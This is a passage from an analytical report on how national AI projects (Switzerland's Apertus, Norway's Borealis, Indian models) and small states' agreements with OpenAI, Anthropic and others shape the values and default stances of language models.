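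In training, the team applied the charter only to controversial prompts, those where the answer depends on a person's moral or political commitments. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, classified most of the prompts. It agreed with human labels 73 per cent of the time, though the humans were unanimous on only about half the prompts. The team ended up with about 73,000 controversial prompts and 381,000 others.

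Several Llama and Qwen models wrote answers to the controversial prompts, and an early version of Apertus wrote ten more for each prompt. Qwen3-32B then rated every answer from 1 to 9 using the whole charter. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Qwen3-32B gave it, so 60 per cent on 7 and 40 per cent on 8 produced a score of 7.4. Qwen3-32B also compared the five best answers in pairs.

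The training method turned these scores into ranks. An answer's reward was the share of Apertus's own ten answers whose scores it matched or beat, so eight out of ten gave a reward of 0.8. Training then made high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

A Chinese model therefore decided what the Swiss principles required in each case. To check its scoring, the team had the same model make good answers worse step by step, then tested whether the scores fell. This test shows that the judge model can recognise a bad answer, but not that it can tell what the Swiss would prefer. Schlag confirms in a set of slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, that the team trained Apertus's behaviour without direct human feedback. An Estonian charter of this kind might lead a model to ask the mother about her plans, because one article protects personal autonomy,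 but its principles are too general for a judge model to infer how long a leave is normal in Estonia.

The model could also have picked up foreign habits during fine-tuning. Only 226 of the 4.2 million fine-tuning examples were about the charter, while about 299,000 were ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues' models had picked up WildChat's neutral stance on immigration. Pretraining from scratch does not protect a country from this, because the model picks up the stance afterwards, from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

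### What the charter changed

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026 and renamed the document the Apertus Charter (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way of training on the charter. Apertus answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model uses the charter to generate comments on how to improve the answer. The software adds these comments to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the answer. Training then moves Apertus towards those probabilities when it is given the prompt alone. The team also tried using Apertus to generate the comments on its own answers. This improved adherence to the charter slightly more but lowered mathematics performance by about 3 per cent, so the team kept Qwen.

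Only the 8-billion-parameter model went through the charter stage. On a test of adherence to the charter, it scored 34.3 per cent before preference training, 56.8 after it and 66.7 after the charter stage. Preference training produced more than two thirds of the gain, even though its judge rated answers on helpfulness and not on adherence to the charter. The larger model rose from 50.9 to 72.2 per cent with preference training alone. A high charter score therefore seems mostly to reflect what developers everywhere want from an assistant.

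The team skipped the charter stage for the larger model because in trials it had made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to settings that differed between training runs. With the settings corrected, the charter stage added only about 2 per cent to the larger model's adherence.

The most recognisably Swiss instructions for Apertus 1.5 are in its system prompt, which appears on the model's page at LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. The model is told to prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes and gradual change to abrupt change, and to write German without the letter ß. Anyone who runs the model can delete these instructions.

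### Apertus after a year

Xu and colleagues also tested how much the model knows about Switzerland. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. No model was allowed to reason before answering.

| | Parameters | Questions about Switzerland | General knowledge in English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 67.3 | 70.1 | 34.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 69.8 | 76.5 | 64.0 |
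| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 74.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 74.3 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 77.8 | 90.5 | 96.4 |

The Swiss model is less accurate on questions about Switzerland than American and Chinese models under half its size. If knowledge were the goal, a Swiss ministry would do better to download a foreign model such as Gemma.

Part of the gap comes from the team's decision to use only text it could lawfully redistribute. In a trial with the first version, removing fine-tuning examples with unsuitable licences cut the score on one general-knowledge test from 51.3 to 25.3 per cent. The score on Swiss questions fell only from 59.0 to 57.9 per cent, so the rule lowers performance less where the national interest is strongest.

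The case for Apertus is stronger in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Romansh has about 60,000 speakers, so a commercial developer has little reason to put together training data for it. The Apertus team put together about 46,000 fine-tuning examples, including dictionary entries and translations, covering the language's six main written varieties. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reports that Apertus has become clearly better at Romansh. It cites the Romansh umbrella organisation, which isn't a neutral source because it credits its own translation system with part of the improvement.

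Some early users called Apertus "unusable". Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that a year later it had passed four million downloads and that the team knew of at least 70 outside deployments. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times without building anything with it. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus. This mainly benefits its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages.

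Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had not used Apertus for any client. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than the first, and the model more often indicated that it lacked information, but its answers still strayed too often from the sources provided. ZüriCityGPT, Liip's tool for answering residents' questions about Zurich, switched to the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* notes that Spain's public model ALIA, which specialises in the country's co-official languages, also had early problems.

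Other critics focus on bias. Ibrahim (2025) found in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. In the SATW interview *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang similarly argues that stereotyping persists in Apertus despite its transparency. Publishing the training data lets outsiders look for the cause of these biases but doesn't correct them.

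The builders reply that people are judging Apertus by the wrong standard. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Ibrahim that it was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to adapt. Schlag says much the same in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). This is a fair answer about capability but a weaker one about values, because a model that few people use can't do much to change the advice people get. The team has begun to address the lack of human feedback. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the team agreed with Proton, which offers the AI assistant Lumo, to receive feedback that users volunteer.

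### Norway's adaptation of Gemma

After the Mímir experiment showed how much newspapers can help, the Norwegian state decided to pay for them. In December 2025 the National Library signed a contract with Kopinor, which represents rights holders. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, the library pays 45 million kroner (roughly €4 million) a year, rising with inflation. The contract covers the text of newspapers but not magazines, the specialist press or pictures. Publishers can withdraw their titles from future training.

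Under the contract, the library can't pass the newspapers' text on to outside companies. Google or OpenAI would need permission from the rights holders. The Norwegian state can therefore train its own model on the text it has paid for, but it can't publish that text in a public corpus.

The finished model's licence also bars users from trying to recreate the training text or offering a service mainly meant to replace access to the newspapers (National Library of Norway, 2026). It otherwise allows commercial use, but these restrictions mean it doesn't count as open source.

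So far the library has used very little of what it pays for. The training data for the full and open versions of Borealis differs only by about 10,000 fine-tuning tasks made from newspapers, in which the model writes a headline or an introduction. The National Library of Norway (2026) reports that the full version does slightly better on some tests, but it expects larger differences only once it has pretrained a model on the newspapers.

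The library aligned Borealis with a method called prompt baking, which trains a model to behave as intended without the system prompt that first made it do so. Suppose the model responds to the mother's question by first asking about her plans 20 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of the time when a system prompt tells it to. Baking trains the model towards 60 per cent without the prompt. The library added only part of the resulting change to the released model, because the full change made it less useful. Even so, the released models are usually slightly worse than the versions without baking.

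Prompt baking is attractive to a small state because officials can write down what they want in plain language and don't need a large set of example answers. It also turns an instruction that any user could delete into part of the model. But it can only build in what the model could already do when prompted, so it can't supply a Norwegian rule that Gemma never learned.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of Gemma's default stance remains in Borealis. The announcement covers language, knowledge, instruction following and safety. A good deal of the stance probably remains, since the library left Google's pretraining in place. However, fine-tuning alone changed stances considerably in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. Arif and colleagues found that naming the country in a question removed much, but not all, of their models' lean towards English-speaking countries. A baked instruction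 to assume that the user lives in Norway might have about the same effect.

Gemma 3 and Borealis are both free to download, so anyone could check this. A researcher would ask both models the same open questions about work and family in Norwegian, without naming Norway, and have Norwegians read the answers.

### Six Indian models

The best evidence that national models keep foreign values comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones, including GPT-4o, on two tests of values and two of everyday customs.

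The researchers began with ten questions from the World Values Survey that place countries on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. When they asked the models these questions in English without further instructions, every Indian model landed further from India on the map than the United States does.

Next came 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the model's answers resembled each country's, on a scale where 1 means identical, and calculated

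tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

If a model scored 0.5 for India and 0.6 for the United States, and the two countries scored 0.5 with each other, the tilt would be (0.5 − 0.6) ÷ 0.5 = −0.2, or 20 per cent of the way towards the American position. Three of the six Indian models leaned clearly towards the United States, and the others were close to neutral. Sarvam-M, generally the strongest, tilted 22 per cent towards the United States, more than Mistral 3.1, the French model its builders had started from.

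A model's disagreement with public opinion isn't always a failure. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, about 53 per cent of Indians called it very or somewhat good, while Sarvam-M answered "very bad" 98 per cent of the time. An Indian government might well prefer the model's answer.

The tests of customs avoid this problem because their questions have accepted answers. The table compares adapted models with the global models they came from on 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture.

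| Global model | Indian model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

In the last test, the models had to judge whether behaviour in a social situation, such as a guest passing the salt with her left hand, was acceptable in India. Sarvam-M got 35 per cent right and Mistral 61 per cent.

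These comparisons are uncertain because the tests were small. A difference of two percentage points on 46 questions is about one question, and the etiquette test had only 29 Indian scenarios. The researchers ran each question many times, which reduces random variation in the answers but doesn't make up for having so few questions. They also compared the Indian models with the global developers' finished assistants, although the Indian builders often started from versions without post-training. Some of the loss may therefore reflect weaker instruction tuning. Even allowing for this, adaptation brought no clear gain in knowledge of Indian customs.

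Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether this matters when people use the models. They asked 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to unaided texts than those written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559). For food and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still described them in the style of a travel brochure, with spices that "tell a story".

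The researchers think the builders trained on too little Indian text, or on text translated from English, so the training did not outweigh what the global model had already learned. Three of the six models had learned from English instructions machine-translated into Hindi or other Indian languages. The Welsh model built on Nvidia's Nemotron also relied on machine-translated data, so it may have the same weakness. For example, a translated conversation about asking for time off work teaches a model to say in Welsh what an American would say.

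This explanation fits most of the results, but Agarwal and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. An Indian company apparently pretrained one of the Indian models, Krutrim-2, from scratch, yet the model still leaned towards the United States. Controlling pretraining evidently isn't enough if most of the available text comes from elsewhere.

A builder could object that these are small, early models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the models are prototypes but argue for testing them now, before governments and companies spend far more on larger versions. The study also provides little evidence about projects that write thousands of original local answers, because none of the six seems to have done that on a large scale.

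### What the money buys

According to Schlag's slides, training the larger Apertus model took up to 4,096 chips for three months, or about 8.8 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, renting that computing would cost roughly $18 million to $27 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and the further training for version 1.5. The Swiss team didn't pay this price because it used a public supercomputer, but other researchers could have used that computing time instead.

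The charter stage of version 1.5, which is aimed directly at values, took two hours on 128 chips, or less than $1,000 of compute at the same prices. The expensive part of a national model is pretraining, which Switzerland needed for openness and legal certainty. A small state that mainly cares about a model's default stance could therefore start from a strong open-weight model, as Norway did, and spend its money on people who write and check answers. Estonia could build on the EstLLM project, which adapted Llama.

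Any national model also needs replacing as it falls behind. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. The Swiss team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027. A state can catch up more cheaply by adapting a foreign company's model, because it can repeat its fine-tuning on each new release, but it then depends on that company continuing to publish its models.

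A government that trains its own model mainly gains control over its own services. An Estonian benefits office could run an adapted model on its own computers, keep parents' details in the country and decide how the model answers. No company could change or withdraw the model. Parents would notice a difference only if they used the office's service.

### What other developers reuse

A national model might still influence foreign ones if foreign developers reuse its data, tests or methods. AI Singapore has adapted the Swiss model Apertus for a version of SEA-LION, its family of South-East Asian models. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the attraction was knowing exactly what data the Swiss had used and how they had trained the model. AI Singapore adopted Swiss methods and openness, but there is no sign that it wanted Swiss views on consensus.

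So far Apertus has taken more from other developers' work than it has contributed to theirs. The team borrowed from Anthropic the idea of training on a written list of principles. For version 1.5 it took its preference prompts from the Allen Institute's OLMo project and had Alibaba's models judge the answers. This is sensible for a team with limited money, but it means a model meant to reduce dependence on foreign developers has inherited some of their judgements.

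Foreign developers can probably adopt a jurisdiction's tests more easily than its models. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus on 1,600 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of Zurich law examinations, by rewarding correct answers. They could then no longer use LEXam as an independent test of Apertus. A foreign developer could train on the same questions, which would teach its model some Swiss law.

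The Swiss team has also released its fine-tuning examples and preference data under permissive licences, and Norway has published the fine-tuning data for the open version of Borealis. Other developers can add this material to their own post-training without using either model. Norway's public data leaves out the newspaper tasks, so the text the state pays 45 million kroner a year for is the least likely to reach a foreign model.

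## What have governments obtained by negotiating with developers?

A government can also ask a foreign developer to adapt the model its citizens already use. Iceland, Wales and Estonia have made agreements of this kind, in which the two sides contributed the following:

| Agreement | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland and OpenAI, 2023 | Text, tests and volunteers' corrections | Trained GPT-4 on the corrections and later models on the text |
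| Wales and OpenAI, 2024 | Welsh data and software, free to anyone | General aim of better Welsh; transcribed handwriting |
| Iceland and Anthropic, 2025 | Teachers to try Claude in a pilot | Access, training and support |
| Estonia and OpenAI, 2025 | A national school programme, half of it state-funded | A version of ChatGPT adapted to Estonian schools |
| Wales and Cosine, 2026 | Expertise and pointers to public data | Aim of better Welsh in Cosine's model |

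### Icelandic in GPT-4

In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to the United States to show technology companies the language data the Icelandic state had paid for. According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and the language-technology company Miðeind.

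OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* reports that Miðeind's attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had disappointing results because GPT-3 could not write correct Icelandic. For GPT-4, Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, put together a team of 40 volunteers. They gave the model prompts, chose the best of four answers to each and edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI then trained the model on their choices and corrections.

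OpenAI says this method produces results with just 100 examples. GPT-4 was a much stronger model than the one used in the first attempt and already wrote better Icelandic before the volunteers began, so the 3,000-fold reduction in examples may not be due to the method alone. OpenAI illustrates the progress by comparing single answers from two different models, which doesn't show what the volunteers added. For example, GPT-3 gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name as "Donaldi the Fool", while GPT-4 correctly gave it as Andrés Önd.

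After the first round of training, a volunteer asked GPT-4 whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in prams. It answered yes and explained why parents approve, but made several grammatical mistakes in Icelandic. The language of a question also affected which countries its answer covered. When asked in Icelandic how many people sit in parliament, it gave the figure for Iceland, but when asked in English it listed several larger countries.

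Neither OpenAI nor the ministry gives scores from before and after the volunteers' work. The ministry says that Miðeind's tests confirmed gradual improvement with each GPT update, but the models might have improved anyway as they grew. It also says that Iceland has made over four billion words available to OpenAI, and that OpenAI used the state's high-quality text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model up to September 2024. This is much firmer than anything Estonia has been able to report about its corpus, although the ministry wrote its account with Miðeind, which has an interest in the project's success.

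Iceland has not announced any guarantee that later models will keep the improvement. Other developers' newer models have sometimes been worse at Icelandic than the ones they replaced.

Miðeind told OpenAI's engineers that their models processed Icelandic inefficiently, a problem that more text alone probably wouldn't have solved, and supported rare letters poorly. Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, and a vocabulary built mainly from English splits Icelandic words into many small pieces. The ministry explains that the amount of calculation typically grows with the square of a text's length in tokens, so a passage that needs twice as many tokens can take four times as much calculation. The ministry credits these exchanges with helping to improve later models, especially GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary, though OpenAI presumably wanted to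 improve support for more widely spoken languages too.

The Icelandic state also had to negotiate with the country's authors, who worried about lost sales and about models imitating their style. The language programme and the Writers' Union agreed to cut manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them and leave out authors' names by default. A model can learn literary Icelandic from the fragments, but not how a character's decision turns out 200 pages later, which is probably part of how novels convey values.

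The collaboration was mostly about language. The ministry wants future work to also cover local history, norms and bias. In its example, a model asked who discovered America might answer Leifur Eiríksson in Icelandic and Columbus in English. In 2024 Iceland was also preparing a campaign in which the public would judge what counts as toxic or biased speech in Icelandic, because it believed technology companies should not decide this alone. Such judgements would be much closer to values than the grammar corrections were, but the ministry mentions no promise by OpenAI to train on them.

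### Wales tries twice

Wales followed in June 2024 with a data partnership. The Welsh Government (2024) announced that the partnership would build open data archives to improve how well AI models handle Welsh. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said the company wanted its models to understand as many languages and cultures as possible. The announcement set no target for ChatGPT's Welsh and no deadline.

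Two years later, the Welsh Government's *Welsh technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) reported that Wales had since shared resources it had funded, which it also gives away to everyone else. OpenAI had transcribed Welsh handwriting in a joint project with the National Library of Wales, and anyone can inspect the results. The transcription could be useful because it turns pages that models could barely use into new Welsh text. But the government's summary gives no measurement of whether ChatGPT's Welsh improved.

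Microsoft has made more visible changes for Wales. Its Teams software offers simultaneous interpretation and bilingual transcription, and its assistant Copilot now supports Welsh. Bilingual meetings are common in Wales, so Microsoft presumably had paying customers who needed these features.

In September 2026 the government announced a second partnership, with the London company Cosine. Peters (2026), in *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again*, notes that it resembles the OpenAI agreement of two years earlier. Stubbs (2026), in *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*, reports that Wales will provide data, resources and expertise. The Welsh Government's (2025) list of updates describes a more modest commitment to "signpost" Cosine to publicly available data, which the company could already download.

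Cosine also seems less likely than OpenAI to reach Welsh households. It aims to finish Lumen Sovereign, a model that customers will run on their own systems, by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026). The first uses include cybersecurity and checks for money laundering. Organisations that signed memoranda with Cosine will help define the model's governance standards. This gives them more say in its behaviour than Wales has announced for itself.

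### A tutor for Estonian schools

Estonia has gone further in changing how a model behaves. Its Ministry of Education and Research opened talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, according to the ministry's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. The resulting programme, AI Leap, gets half its money from the state and half from private donors and companies. It gives upper secondary schools an app based on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education.

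Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted the app together. Researchers at the University of Tartu helped turn it into a Socratic tutor, which prompts students with questions instead of just giving them answers. The Institute of the Estonian Language works on the app's cultural accuracy, and AI Leap's team refines the app's system instructions when users complain.

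Socratic tutoring reflects a judgement about how young people ought to learn, and it is the clearest case among these agreements of a small state changing a frontier model's default behaviour. OpenAI probably found the request easy to grant, since schools in other countries are likely to want the same thing. The change applies only inside the school app, so an Estonian mother who asks ordinary ChatGPT about parental leave won't notice any difference.

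Safety advice has been harder to adapt. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, told Thian that students use AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal problems. A student in danger needs to be referred to local youth services and 112, the European emergency number, not the American 911. Visak said AI Leap was still pushing its partners to think about this. Outsiders with access to the app could easily test it by asking a few hundred questions in Estonian that a student in danger might ask, and counting the answers that give the wrong number.

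Some of the protection comes from Estonian law rather than the agreement. Visak says a recent law treats a student's chats as private correspondence, which teachers cannot read without the student's explicit consent. Estonia could adopt this rule without OpenAI changing the model.

OpenAI (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT Edu had reached over 20,000 Estonian students. That month the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said in an interview that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform, according to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026). Both figures can be true if OpenAI counted students with access. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings of a study with AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford, but the study is about learning, so it may not show whether the app's advice suits Estonia. Eurydice reports that the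 programme is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year.

### Agreements that mainly provide access

Iceland's agreement with Anthropic, announced in November 2025, was narrower than its earlier work with OpenAI. Anthropic called it one of the first comprehensive national AI education pilots (quoted in Min, 2025, *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland*). *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, an article from the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, reports that about 260 upper secondary and vocational teachers (14 per cent) received Claude and about 300 primary and lower secondary teachers (5 per cent) received Google's Gemini, for a trial from October 2025 to April 2026.

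Digital Watch's *Claude arrives in Icelandic classrooms through national teacher pilot* lists access, training and support as the terms and mentions safeguarding the Icelandic language as an aim. These terms help teachers use Claude as it is. The pilot sensibly tried two suppliers, but their tools went to different kinds of school, so it can't show which one suits Icelandic teaching better. Anthropic later cited the pilot when it announced an education agreement with Rwanda.

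Other small states made similar agreements in 2026. OpenAI's education programme includes Slovakia, Jordan, and Trinidad and Tobago, and Singapore joined in May. OpenAI reports results on use and satisfaction from these countries. In Slovakia, for example, more than nine in ten university educators surveyed said they were more productive. None of the results measures whether the models' answers fit local law or customs.

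*Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November 2026 two Icelandic agencies that protect the state's computer systems were admitted to a screening programme for a specialised OpenAI security model. Such access can be valuable in itself, but it does not change the model's values.

### What OpenAI lets a country change

When OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for countries, it promised citizens a customised ChatGPT, "localized in their language and for their culture". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* called how far that customisation would go one of the big questions. OpenAI's localisation policy of February 2026 partly answers that question.

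In every deployment, the policy prohibits OpenAI's models from enabling persecution or mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic life. In OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT must also identify any information it adds.

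OpenAI doesn't discuss parental leave, but its rules suggest how it might respond to four requests from Estonia:

| Request | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Apply Estonian law to questions in Estonian | Yes, if the user seems to live in Estonia |
| Mention how long Estonian parents usually stay at home | Probably yes, since this is a relevant fact |
| Treat a long leave as the normal choice | Unclear |
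| Leave out the reasons for returning early | No, unless the law requires it, and then ChatGPT must disclose the omission |

The third request matters most for the mother's question. Two answers can contain the same facts and still give different advice, because one opens with the option of staying at home and the other with a talk with her manager. Estonia can ask for a different opening if OpenAI treats that as a matter of tone, but not if OpenAI treats it as a change to the balance of facts. The global model's balance isn't neutral, and if it already leans towards American expectations about work, a rule against changing the balance protects that leaning.

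OpenAI has a good reason to be strict. A government that could adjust the balance on parental leave might ask for the same on protests or corruption. OpenAI's partners include the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House rates "not free". A rule that applies to every partner has to work for the least democratic of them, even if this makes it too strict for Estonia.

A government may have more influence over a model's values as an ordinary customer building its own service than as an official partner. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for something else. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can change the tone, the format and even the point of view, within safety limits. Changing the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity takes an explicit instruction.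 An Estonian benefits office could therefore tell its own assistant to treat long leave as normal, while the same government might not get that change in ChatGPT.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so the Spec doesn't guarantee their behaviour. OpenAI admits that training can accidentally teach models the opposite of what it says, and publishes test scenarios to measure how well they comply.

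Governments can try to influence OpenAI's Model Spec, since OpenAI accepts public feedback on it and says it has made many changes as a result. Estonia could propose a rule that a model should work out which country a person lives in before advising on legal rights or family life. It could also submit a sample question with a good and a bad answer, a format the Model Spec already uses. Such a rule would help every small country, and OpenAI might accept it more readily than a special exception for Estonia.

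The charter for the Swiss model Apertus starts from one country's constitutional values, but neither it nor the Model Spec contains detailed rules about a country's customs. Both leave such rules to instructions added later.

### Sources of bargaining power

Small countries can't threaten a developer with the loss of much business. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in May 2026. If all 1.3 million Estonians used it every week, they would make up 0.14 per cent of that total.

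A corpus gives a government less bargaining power than it might expect. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) cite Iceland as a country that traded data for access. That fits poorly with the ministry's account, in which Iceland's language programme released its results under open licences, so OpenAI could use them without an agreement. Iceland's scarcer contributions were its volunteers, its tests and its experts' time, which it offered when OpenAI wanted to learn how to improve its models in small languages. The ministry calls Icelandic a valuable test case. Countries that approach a developer later have less to teach it, unless they hold useful text that they haven't yet published.

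A government has more bargaining power as a customer, because it can decide whether to renew a contract. Estonia offers a whole age group of users and a research partnership, and works with Google as well as OpenAI. It can make better behaviour a condition of expanding the programme, as long as schools don't become too dependent on one app to switch.

Rivalry between the United States and China may also help small countries negotiate. OpenAI presents its country programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI and coordinates it with the US government. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, describes emerging economies and middle powers as increasingly important partners and argues that the United States has limited time to shape how AI spreads. A small country could use that to ask for better terms. But in its original offer, OpenAI also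 expected partners to invest in its global network of data centres, which few small countries can afford.

Small countries could also act together. Iceland's ministry proposes an international project to bring together language communities, AI companies, researchers and bodies such as UNESCO. It would fund research and maintain shared datasets, licensing guidelines, and tests of language, cultural knowledge and bias.

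The most interesting part is a single score for how well a model serves many languages, which would reward both a high average and small differences between languages. The ministry gives no formula, but one option is

score = average − standard deviation

Suppose one model scores 95 in nine languages and 45 in the tenth. Its average is 90 and its standard deviation is 15, so its final score is 75. Another model scores 85 in all ten languages, so its final score is 85. The second model ranks higher despite its lower average, which gives the first model's developer a reason to improve the model's performance in its worst language.

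Such a body would make it cheaper for developers to support small languages, but it would have little to bargain with. The ministry wants the data to be open, so members couldn't withhold it from a company that ignored their tests. Joint procurement would put more pressure on developers. For example, several countries could agree to buy school assistants only from companies that reach a minimum score in each of their languages.

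In Europe, regional law has already produced stronger promises on data and continuity of service, but nothing comparable on a model's default stance. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have committed to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Large companies evidently make costly commitments when a big market with strict laws requires them.

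### Adapted access or dependence

Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed products that American technology companies sell to governments as "AI sovereignty". They conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". A country may get local data storage and a customised assistant from OpenAI, but it can't inspect or modify the underlying model. It also can't make the company stay, as Britain found when OpenAI shelved a planned data-centre project there.

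OpenAI replies that only a few countries can build frontier models, so most people are better served by adapting the best one available. Apertus's weaker results on questions about Switzerland support this argument with respect to knowledge, but they have no bearing on who controls the model. A government might reasonably accept a slightly weaker model it controls for deciding benefit claims but want the strongest one for teaching chemistry.

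The brief recommends deciding how much dependence to accept instead of trying to end it, and suggests open-weight models as one way to keep more control. HAI discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that one of the brief's four authors consults for Google. The brief still criticizes all four companies. It relies on public descriptions of the products, which show more about who controls them than about how well they serve citizens.

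A developer's own government can also prevent it from keeping its promises. In June 2026, according to the analyst firm HFS Research, an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its most capable models. Anthropic disputed the order but disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide overnight, and customers had no contractual remedy. The interruption was evidently temporary, since a later Fable model was included in the Thai legal test. Even so, an Estonian school or court that relied on one of these models would have lost it without warning, whatever Anthropic had promised about Estonian values.

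Icelanders are debating how much to rely on foreign companies. In March 2026 the minister for culture, innovation and universities, Logi Einarsson, defined AI sovereignty as a nation's ability to develop, host and influence AI technology. Hafsteinn Einarsson's opinion piece *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* (2026) argues in its title that Iceland doesn't need to buy that sovereignty from abroad. In October a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on subjects including language technology, data and copyright (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026).

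### Promises about values

None of these agreements is publicly known to contain an enforceable commitment on values. Iceland and Wales obtained cooperation on language. Estonia obtained a tutor that behaves differently, but has not announced any right to keep that behaviour when OpenAI replaces the model. OpenAI's localisation policy is the most detailed statement on the subject, but OpenAI wrote it alone and can change it. The policy mainly limits what governments may ask for, and it gives them no right to a particular result.

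Estonia could try to write such a commitment into its next school contract. Each new model would have to take a test of default stance, marked by Estonian readers, before it replaced the old one. If the score fell below an agreed minimum, schools could keep the old model for a time or end the contract without penalty.

Some answers would be easy to mark. An answer that tells an Estonian teenager to call 911 is wrong, and so is one that applies American law to an Estonian parent. Agreeing on a good answer about returning to work would be much harder, because Estonians themselves disagree about it.

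## Whose values does a state publish?

Estonians disagree about when a mother should go back to work, and a national corpus contains far more text from some of them than from others. Pollsters try to include each group of citizens in proportion to its size, but in a corpus people who write more count for more, so a columnist who writes about family policy every week outweighs thousands of parents who never publish anything.

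### Who gets into a corpus

On parental leave, newspapers mostly contribute the views of journalists and the people they quote, and parliamentary records contribute the views of politicians defending a party's position. Court rulings describe the few families whose dispute with an employer reached court. A novel from 1900 may describe a mother who has no job to return to. Web forums come closest to parents' own words, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that younger men write a disproportionate share of the text that models train on.

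Norway's Mímir experiment shows the proportions in one real collection. De la Rosa and colleagues counted the words in its protected books and newspapers:

| Part of the collection | Billion words |
|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 |
| Books | 18.1 |
| – non-fiction | 12.4 |
| – fiction | 5.3 |
| – written in Norwegian | 13.4 |
| – translated | 4.7 |

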